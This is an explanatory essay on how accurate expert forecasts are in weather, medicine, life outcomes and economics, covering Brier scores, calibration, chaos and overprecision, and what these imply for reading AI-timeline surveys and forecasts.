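# How accurate expert forecasts are in hard-to-predict fields, and what that implies for AI timelines

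## What makes a forecast accurate, and what is an AI timeline?

An expert forecast is a judgement about the future by someone with specialist knowledge of the subject. Governments, companies and households use such forecasts for the weather, the economy, elections, wars and new technology, but their quality varies greatly from field to field. Meteorologists are good at predicting the next day's rain, for example, while economists are bad at predicting recessions. On politics, the best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to put probabilities on political and economic outcomes and tracked the results for almost 20 years. Each question had three possible answers, such as a government retaining, losing or strengthening its position after the next election. The economist Jason Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts barely beat a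 rule that gives every answer a one-in-three chance, and that they did no better inside their own specialism than outside it.

AI researchers and professional forecasters now publish dates for human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. These dates range from a year or two away to the next century. A reader could take such a date at face value, ignore it, push it back some years, or treat it as the middle of a much wider range. The best choice depends on how expert forecasts in other fields have gone wrong, because a poor record can reflect several different faults.

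### Scoring a probability

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which days to take an umbrella. Collins calls this kind of forecaster a fence sitter.

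The Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is each stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything always earns 0.25. (The original formula in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so older scores for yes-or-no events are exactly twice as large.)

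Suppose that seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 70% each time has a squared error of 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average, or Brier score, of 0.21. Saying 50% each time scores 0.25. Saying 95% each time scores 0.2725, worse than the 50% forecasts, even though most of the events happened. Almost all of that score comes from the three events that didn't happen, each with a squared error of 0.9025. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the general rule: a forecast that differs from the true probability by some amount adds the square of that amount to the expected score. An error of 10 points adds 0.01, and an error of 25 points adds 0.0625.

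None of these three forecasters distinguished between the events. Statisticians separate that failing from poor calibration by splitting the score into parts. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) writes the score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster who predicts them. For yes-or-no events, it is the base rate times one minus the base rate (*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, 2023), which in the example is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table adds a fourth forecaster, who said 100% for five events that all happened and 40% for the other five, two of which happened.

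| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 95% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |
| 100% for five events, 40% for five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Improving calibration alone can make forecasts less accurate. Resin examined a proposed method for correcting the probabilities produced by software that sorts pictures into ten classes. The method adjusts each class separately and skips the usual step of making the results add up to 100%. It cut miscalibration to a seventh of its former level, but the corrected probabilities distinguished between pictures so much less well that the Brier score more than doubled and the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 11%.

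Conversely, forecasts can be useful but poorly calibrated, as in Brier's own data. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when the forecaster gave a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster gave a chance below 20%. The forecaster could tell when rain was more likely, and anyone with that record could have improved on the forecasts by treating 80% or more as a 50% chance.

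A Brier score means little without a baseline to compare it with, such as the score from a simple rule like "no change" or "the trend continues" that a skilled forecaster should beat. Hoessly points out that even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has an expected score of 0.25 on coin flips but 0.09 on events with a 10% chance, so an expert on rare events can score well by calling every event unlikely. Brier's baseline was the local frequency of rain. Over ten days, three of them wet, forecasting 30% each day would have scored 0.42 on the original doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Tetlock's baseline, an equal split between three answers, is much weaker, yet experts barely beat it.

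### Ranges, leanings and scatter

When forecasting a quantity or date, experts often give a range. Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, so 80% ranges should have 80% coverage. Overprecision means stating ranges that are too narrow. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence, which are overrating one's own performance and overrating one's standing relative to others. A person who does neither can still give ranges that are far too narrow.

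Collins's *The three faces of overconfidence* describes the usual test for overprecision, which is to ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer and count how many of the ranges do. The result depends on how the question is asked. A blog post co-written by the philosopher Mandelkern cites an experiment on 80% ranges, in which ranges that people named outright contained the truth 39% of the time, compared with 57% when people gave the lower and upper limits as two separate judgements. Both figures are far short of 80%, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat overprecision as a fixed quantity that can be measured once and corrected for everywhere.

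Coverage alone does not show whether the misses fall mostly on one side. Bias is error in one direction, such as dates that are on average too early, and noise is error that scatters both ways. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain the difference with a fair coin tossed twice. The right probability for two heads is 25%. A biased forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is too high every time. A noisy forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and says 50% if it was heads or 0% if it was tails. Those answers average 25%, so they are not biased, but they vary with irrelevant information. Averaging the answers of many noisy forecasters, each misled by a different toss, gives a result close to 25%, but averaging forecasters who all believe in the 60% coin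 still gives 36%.

Satopää and colleagues call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event, and the arrival of human-level AI is a single event. If a hundred experts say 2045, we can't tell from their answers whether they share a mistake. Evidence of bias has to come from other forecasts, either of smaller AI milestones or on different subjects.

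That evidence also builds up slowly when the forecast horizon is long. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. A rain forecaster with a one-day horizon gets hundreds of results a year, while someone who predicts an AI milestone for 2050 may never get one.

### What an AI timeline looks like

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined level. It usually appears as a cumulative curve that shows, for each year, the probability that AI will have reached that level by then. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 100%, since a forecaster may think AI might never reach the level. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

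Hardly any expert draws such a curve. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. About half filled in the years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the rest filled in the probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth hump with a long right-hand tail, to each person's three points and averaged the resulting curves year by year. If one researcher's curve is at 80% in 2040 and another's is at 10%, their average is 45%. The combined curve crossed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

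The 2047 date depends partly on how the survey answers are analysed. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reworked the data and found that the gamma curves fit some individuals' answers very badly, but that replacing them with curves that passed exactly through everyone's points barely changed the combined forecast. Using the median probability at each year instead of the average, and pooling the answers with those to a closely related question about occupations, moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2073.

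The wording of the question also affects forecasts. People asked for the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave a median answer of 20 years away, while people asked for the probability of this 20 years away gave a median answer of only 30%.

Published charts of the survey also show a narrow 95% band around the curve, which is easy to misread. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, so a large sample makes it narrow even when respondents disagree widely, as they did here. In Adamczewski's pooled version, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048. Adamczewski prefers quoting two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, to quoting any single year.

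Individual timelines lose just as much when a median stands in for them. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, takes the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a well-known believer in early dates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. The single most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. "Four years" is a poor summary of that. (The numbers have since moved a long way. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo among them, put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.)

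Because the curves are lopsided, the most likely year and the median can differ, and journalists have confused the two. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year for an explosive speed-up in AI progress was 2027 and his median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Months later, several newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says these reports compared the old most likely year with newer figures based on medians. The medians had moved later, but switching from the most likely year to the median adds a year of apparent delay even when nobody has changed their forecast.

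A median can also depend on a condition that gets left out when people repeat it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence. It defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the experts gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that the median implies gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

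### Moving a timeline and stretching it

Discounting a forecast means moving its central estimate, or giving the forecast less weight, because of its source's record. Widening a forecast means keeping its central estimate but spreading the probability over a larger range. For example, an expert at the end of 2026 might give a median wait of 20 years for human-level AI, with an 80% range of 10 to 40 years. The discounted version below multiplies every wait by 1.5. The widened version keeps the median at 20 years, with an 80% range of 5 to 80 years.

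| Timeline | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance by 2036 | Chance after 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2036 | 2046 | 2066 | 10% | 10% |
| Discounted | 2041 | 2056 | 2086 | 2% | 30% |
| Widened | 2031 | 2046 | 2106 | 26% | 26% |

The last two columns assume that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, and other shapes would give somewhat different numbers. Discounting and widening both make a very long wait more likely, but discounting lowers the chance of human-level AI within ten years to 2%, while widening raises it to 26%. Someone who says "Experts are often wrong, so there is probably plenty of time" is discounting the forecast, while someone who says "Experts are often wrong, so it could be very soon or a century off" is widening it.

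Giving a forecast less weight differs a little from moving it, because the remaining weight has to go somewhere, usually to a baseline. If a reader splits the weight evenly between this expert's 10% chance by 2036 and a baseline of 2%, the result is 6%. If the baseline is instead a steep trend that gives a 30% chance by 2036, the same split gives 20%, so trusting the expert less brings the date closer.

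## Why are some things easier to forecast than others?

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead and meteorologists can predict rain about ten days ahead, but nobody can reliably predict next week's share prices. This is partly because an eclipse depends on a few regular motions, while a share price depends on what many people will think. It is also partly because forecasters learn faster when they see their results every day than when they see one result in a career, although practice can't remove the limits that come from the subject itself.

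### How small errors grow

Meteorologists know the physical laws that govern the atmosphere, yet they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained why in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). He studied systems that follow fixed rules, contain no randomness and never settle into a repeating cycle. Two states of such a system can differ by an imperceptible amount and still develop into completely different ones, which scientists now call chaos. Because observations of the atmosphere always contain some error, Lorenz concluded that no method could forecast the weather beyond some point.

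One of the paper's examples is simple enough to work by hand. It starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies a rule to it, using each answer as the next number. If the number is below one half, the rule doubles it. If it is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. The table shows the results for two starting numbers that differ by 0.001.

| Step | Starting at 0.200 | Starting at 0.201 | Gap |
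|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

The gap doubles at every step, so after nine steps it covers half the range. Starting ten times closer, at 0.2001, delays this by only about three steps.

In the strict sense, then, a chaotic system is one in which small errors grow exponentially, as a debt does at compound interest. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give a formula for roughly how long a forecast stays useful:

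T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the starting measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the tolerable error is 100 times the starting error, T is about 13.3 days. With instruments ten times more accurate, the ratio rises to 1,000 and T is about 19.9 days. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only about 6.6 days.

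Most everyday errors grow more slowly than this. If a navigator misjudges a ship's speed, the error in its estimated position grows in proportion to time, so a speed estimate ten times as accurate keeps that error within tolerance for ten times as long.

The formula can also overestimate how far ahead we can forecast. Boffetta and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov exponent describes how infinitely small errors grow over an infinitely long time, whereas real errors have a size and their growth rate can depend on it. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, explained why this matters for the weather. A global network of instruments can't observe every squall line and thunderstorm, and errors in features of that size double within hours or even minutes, then spread to larger weather patterns. Even with perfect observations of the large patterns,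 Lorenz expected errors as big as those of 1982 to appear in them after about a day. Halving the observation errors would therefore extend forecasts by less than the three days implied by some models of the time, in which errors doubled in three days.

Better measurement then brings diminishing returns. Suppose that halving the starting error extends the forecast by two days, halving it again adds one more, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would never reach four days, however good the instruments became. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit.

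### Is two weeks the limit for weather forecasts?

Lorenz did not estimate the limit on weather prediction in his 1963 paper, and allowed that it might be "a few days or a few centuries". The familiar figure of two weeks came from a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. According to *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, they based the figure on an estimate that errors double every five days.

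By 1982 Lorenz could measure the doubling time of errors from working forecasts. He used 100 days of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), each reaching up to ten days ahead. He compared forecasts for the same day that were made on different days, such as Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Friday. These started from slightly different pictures of the atmosphere, so the speed at which they diverged showed how fast errors grew inside the model. Small errors doubled in about 2.4 days. The forecasts diverged from the real weather roughly twice as fast as they diverged from each other, so much of the error came from faults in the model, and better models could remove it. Lorenz thought ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

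Progress since then has been steady and slow. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. At that rate, Lorenz's three extra days would have taken about 30 years. This pace is less modest than it looks, because each extra day requires a large cut in the starting error. If errors double every 2.4 days and the model is perfect, the starting error must fall by a quarter for each day gained. In practice, the gains came from better models as well as better observations.

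Machine learning has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be forecast. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Most of them still lose their skill after nine or ten days. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested whether more accurate starting conditions would let such a model forecast much further ahead. They ran GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the result with what happened, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days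 fell by 86% on average, and in a subset of 61 cases that they ran for longer, the results stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments depended on knowing the outcome. Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They still think the results are evidence that large weather patterns are predictable for longer than two weeks, since the adjusted runs matched the real atmosphere and not just another run of the same model.

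AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, which is a difficulty for this view. In a physics-based model, tiny disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while in AI models they grow much more slowly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) describes the same difference in four recent models that produce probabilistic forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to the training data, which leave out small, fast features of the weather. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, six, three and one hours. The 24-hour version had no butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version had something like a butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

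Leaving out the detail therefore helps a model forecast large patterns, but makes it doubtful evidence of how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion, that small errors may matter less to large patterns than meteorologists have supposed, and the question remains open. For forecasts that people can make in practice, a simulation study by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which Vonich and Hakim cite, is a better guide. It suggests that cutting current starting errors to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics by around five days, to about 15 days. That gain is somewhat smaller than the one in the worked example above.

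### Why averages can be predictable

A chaotic system can have very regular averages. In the doubling example, knowing the starting number to only three decimal places isn't enough to predict the number 50 steps later. Yet for nearly every starting number, the long-run average is 0.5 and about a tenth of the values fall between 0.3 and 0.4. (One exception is 0.2, after which the values alternate between 0.4 and 0.8 forever.) Lorenz observed that turbulent fluids also often have orderly statistics, even though their details are disorderly.

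Scientists can say something about the climate decades ahead because climate is the average of weather. Anyone can predict that London will be colder next January than next July, but not which January day will be the coldest. Many forecasts fall between these two cases. Bauer and colleagues put the limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather such as major storms, about a month for large-scale patterns, and about a season for unusual features of the global circulation. ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, but it describes predicting the weather on particular days more than two weeks ahead as extremely hard or perhaps impossible.

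These averages change when the conditions that produce them change. Greenhouse gases alter the climate, so a climate forecast for 2080 requires a forecast of emissions, which depend on governments, prices and inventions.

### The looser kind of chaos

People also call economies and politics chaotic, but usually not in the technical sense that applies to weather. Physicists can write down the atmosphere's equations and measure how quickly errors grow. Economists have no comparable set of fixed equations for a country, which is one of several reasons their work is hard.

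Feedback is one reason some things are harder to forecast than others. If some customers withdraw their money from a bank, others may worry and do the same, until a sound bank fails. Forecasts can also change what they predict. A weather forecast does not affect whether it rains, but a central bank that believes a forecast of recession may cut interest rates and prevent the recession. An epidemic forecast may turn out wrong because people believed it and stayed at home.

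Rare shocks add to the difficulty because there are few past examples to learn from. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe a similar weakness in AI weather models, which are known to fail on extremes without precedent in their training data. The rules can also change, as when a country adopts a new currency or electoral system. After such a change, even a long-run average may be a poor guide, so economic and political forecasters can't always do what meteorologists do and predict averages instead of details.

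AI progress resembles the climate in some respects. The total computing power that companies use to train AI and the average score of leading systems across many tests both depend on the work of thousands of people. One failed project barely changes either measure, just as one storm barely changes a decade's rainfall. Trends in these measures might continue for years even if nobody could predict which company would make the next advance, or in which month.

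The arrival of human-level AI is harder to forecast than a trend, because it depends on when a trend crosses a threshold. Gardeners face a similar problem with the first frost of autumn, but they can use past years to narrow it down to a few weeks. AI forecasters have no past cases to consult, and they disagree about how high the threshold is. Uncertainty about the threshold matters more when progress is slow. Suppose the threshold may be 20 points higher or lower than expected on some scale of capability. If capability rises by 10 points a year, the date is uncertain by two years in each direction. If it rises by only 2 points a year, the date is uncertain by ten years in each direction.

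In other respects AI progress is more like an economy. AI that speeds up AI research would create feedback. A widely believed forecast of early human-level AI could attract investment and bring the date forward, or persuade governments to restrict development and delay it. A war could cut off the supply of chips. A new training method could change how much capability a given amount of computing power produces.

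Nobody has measured how quickly errors grow in forecasts of AI progress, so we can't use the formula for T to work out how many years ahead such forecasts are worth making. The claim that AI progress is chaotic is also a weak reason to expect advanced AI later. Exponential growth in small errors spreads outcomes around a forecast without making late ones more likely, and looser kinds of unpredictability can make the date earlier or later.

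### Who is well calibrated?

Weather forecasters show how good human probability judgements can become. According to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, the US National Weather Service has given the public a chance of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed American programmes of this kind in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* and concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for precipitation and for maximum and minimum temperatures. The temperature result is notable because overprecision is common elsewhere. The forecaster in Brier's 1950 data, by contrast, was poorly calibrated.

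Besides computer guidance and physical theory, these forecasters had an unusual amount of practice. Bauer and colleagues consider it a basic advantage of their field that meteorologists check their forecasts against the actual weather every day, all over the world, so they soon learn whether a change to their methods has worked.

Expert bridge players are another well-calibrated group. In bridge, one pair of players commits to winning a certain number of tricks, called a contract, and within minutes everyone at the table knows whether they succeeded. The psychologist Gideon Keren asked players for the probability that each contract would succeed (*Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, 1987). The experts' probabilities closely matched the results, while amateurs were overconfident.

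This skill did not extend to every forecast about bridge. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their own results before each session and received their scores afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to other players and remembered their past results without bias, yet their predictions were still overconfident. Prompt and accurate feedback was not enough to correct this, perhaps because hope affects predictions about one's own results more than judgements about a particular hand.

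Doctors have long training and see many patients, but their probabilities can be poorly calibrated. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009, first published in 1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied doctors treating possible pneumonia cases at an outpatient clinic. The doctors overestimated the chance of pneumonia, but they responded sensibly to the difference between strong and weak signs of the disease and seemed to take proper account of how common it was. Their discrimination was better than their calibration. *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (1992) reports a similar mixture in estimates for 250 patients who took an exercise test. The doctors could predict how common heart disease was in broad groups of patients, but their probabilities were too high for patients from groups in which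 it was rare.

Part of this error may arise because a doctor's job is to treat patients. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so doctors have reason to act as though the disease were more likely than it is. This habit could easily inflate the probabilities they state. A reader who knew by how much could correct for it, as with Brier's rain forecaster.

### What experts need in order to learn

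The psychologist James Shanteau, in *Competence in Experts* (1992), argued that the nature of the task explains much of the difference between good and bad experts. He listed weather forecasting, chess, livestock judging and astronomy among the fields where experts perform well, and clinical psychology, stockbroking, parole decisions and intelligence analysis among those where they perform poorly. Doctors appeared on both lists. Experts tend to do better when they judge stable physical things rather than human behaviour or changing conditions, when similar problems recur rather than each case being unique, and when they find out how they did.

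The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite sides when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studies of people such as fire commanders who make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must have regular patterns, with cues that signal what is coming, and the expert must have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide, since people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

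The patterns need not make outcomes certain. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, which involves a lot of luck but where good judgement still helps, because the better play wins more often. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor was giving them the disease by examining their tongues by hand without washing between patients, so the predictions came true and strengthened the doctor's confidence in a worthless intuition.

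Forecasts of human-level AI meet these conditions poorly. The event happens at most once, so forecasters have no earlier examples to practise on, and the result may come decades after the forecast. AI researchers get plenty of feedback on whether their experiments worked, but that practice at research may not help them predict dates. Forecasts of next year's AI test scores meet the conditions better, because the results arrive within months and similar questions recur.

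Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, however, and forecasters can also use explicit calculations. Someone who extends a measured trend does not need practised intuition about when human-level AI will arrive. Their forecast depends on whether the trend continues and whether it measures the right thing, and other people can check both.

### When more data does not help

Some things may be hard to forecast even with plenty of information. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this for people's lives in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They used the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The data included almost 13,000 variables from interviews and home visits up to the child's ninth year.

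Salganik and colleagues chose six targets from the age-15 results that researchers were about to release: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance (or "grit"), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. Participants received the early data for every family and the age-15 outcomes for half of them. They had to predict the other half, which the organisers withheld so that nobody could tune a method to fit them. A total of 160 teams submitted predictions, and many used modern machine learning.

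The organisers scored the teams by how much they reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. Perfect predictions would score 1, and predicting the average would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. For yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction, the squared error is the Brier score, so 0.05 means a Brier score only 5% better than you would get by giving every family the same base rate.

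Salganik and colleagues built a simple baseline from only four variables, three describing the mother and one recording the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best of the 160 teams beat it only slightly.

A larger study with more recent measurements might do better, so the result does not prove that lives are unpredictable in principle. Four thousand families are a small sample for 13,000 variables, and the data stopped six years before the outcomes. But the teams had far more information about each family than most forecasters have about their subjects, and much of what decided the outcomes was either missing from the data or had not happened yet when the data were collected. For example, a carer might lose a job because an employer closes, which no interview in the child's early years would have revealed.

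The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the truth. The 160 teams had used different methods on the same data, and nearly all of them were wrong about the same families, those whose lives turned out unexpectedly, so their agreement was little evidence that they were right.

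## How accurate are economic forecasts?

Economic forecasters have some good conditions for learning. They predict growth and inflation repeatedly, governments publish the results within months, and decades of past figures are available. Their forecasts are useful for the next few months, but beyond about a year they do little better than simple rules. Forecasters also rarely predict recessions, and the ranges they give are often much too narrow.

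### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts of annual growth with the outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It uses the consensus forecast, the average of the figures from banks and other private forecasters, and defines a recession as a year in which a country's output fell. This happened 153 times, in about 12% of the years examined. The table counts a recession as foreseen if the consensus was that output would fall.

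| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average error in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points too high |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points too high |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points too high |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points too high |

In January 2008, the consensus forecast was that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009. Forecasters gradually lowered this figure over the next two years, and output fell by about 3%. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than private-sector forecasters. It predicted six of 153 recessions by April of the year before they happened.

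The few early warnings were informative. Of the 13 recessions that the consensus predicted in April of the year before, five happened, which is 38% against a base rate of 12%. Shorter-range warnings can also be wrong. In mid-2022 many economists were nearly certain that a US recession was imminent, and Constable (2025) wrote in March 2025 that it had still not happened.

These counts make forecasters look somewhat worse than they are. An economist who saw a 30% chance of recession could still reasonably have forecast 2% growth as the most likely outcome. The Economist's *GDP predictions are reliable only in the short term* explains that economies usually expand slowly but sometimes shrink sharply. An and colleagues also selected years because they had gone badly, and even an ideal forecaster will look too optimistic about such years. The 153 recessions are not independent tests either, since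 40 of them were in 2009.

The slow revisions are harder to excuse. In October of the recession year, the consensus forecast was still for growth in 35 of the 153 cases. The average error was small, so many of these forecasts must have been near misses.

An and colleagues offer three explanations. Forecasters may lack the information to see a recession coming, they may fear that a false alarm would hurt them more than a correct warning would help them, or they may be slow to accept bad news. Forecasters also missed booms, and in December of a boom year their growth forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Fear of wrongly predicting a recession can't explain that, but a lack of information could, as could a general reluctance to accept surprises, good or bad.

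### How far ahead forecasts are useful

The Economist collected 100,000 forecasts of annual growth in 15 rich countries over 20 years. Four months before the end of the forecast year, the average error was 0.4 percentage points. With a year to go it was 0.8 points, and with 22 months to go it was 1.3 points, which was no better than assuming the previous year's growth rate would repeat.

*How far ahead can we forecast?* (Isiklar and Lahiri, 2006) found a similar result for 18 developed countries between 1989 and 2004. Forecasts made 24 months before the end of the target year beat a "no change" rule in only seven of the countries. The paper concluded that forecasts had little value when made more than 18 months before the end of the target year, or six months before it began.

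Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested whether consensus forecasts were more accurate than simply predicting the long-run average, using a measure much like the score in the study of children's lives. The forecasts covered seven large rich economies and the euro area from 1996 to 2016. Typically, growth forecasts beat the average up to about two quarters ahead and inflation forecasts up to three. The inflation result is less impressive than it looks because the forecasts are for price rises over a whole year, so a forecast for two quarters ahead includes some rises that have already happened. However, the tests can miss weak skill, and economists with better methods might forecast further ahead.

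Forecasters seem to allow for this limit in their central estimates. In 2016 their forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3% for the more distant quarters, almost exactly the average for the period. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* points out that meteorologists generally don't publish forecasts beyond the point where the long-run average does just as well, while economists have no generally accepted cutoff.

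### Ranges that are too narrow

The longest record of economists' stated confidence comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs every quarter. Economists assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, by Campbell and Moore, covers 16,559 of these forecasts made since 1968. According to The Irish Times (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. A summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal (2024) adds that Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism. They explored one half of the data and checked the results on the other half, which makes their findings less likely to be due to chance.

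Overprecision depends heavily on how far ahead forecasters are predicting. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Marco Del Negro, New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2024) compares squared errors in the same survey with the variance (the expected squared error) implied by forecasters' own probabilities. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the implied variance. If outcomes follow a bell curve, 80% ranges that are too narrow by this much would contain the outcome only about 48% to 64% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the errors were smaller than forecasters expected, so their ranges were, if anything, too wide.

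The long-horizon estimates are uncertain, especially for inflation, and depend on how researchers turn the survey answers into smooth curves. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, also link the mismatch between stated variances and actual errors to respondents rounding their probabilities.

Senior finance executives are even more overconfident. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked finance executives, mostly at American companies, to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They repeated the survey every quarter from 2001 to 2011. Each executive also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The return should have fallen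 between the two figures about 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points.

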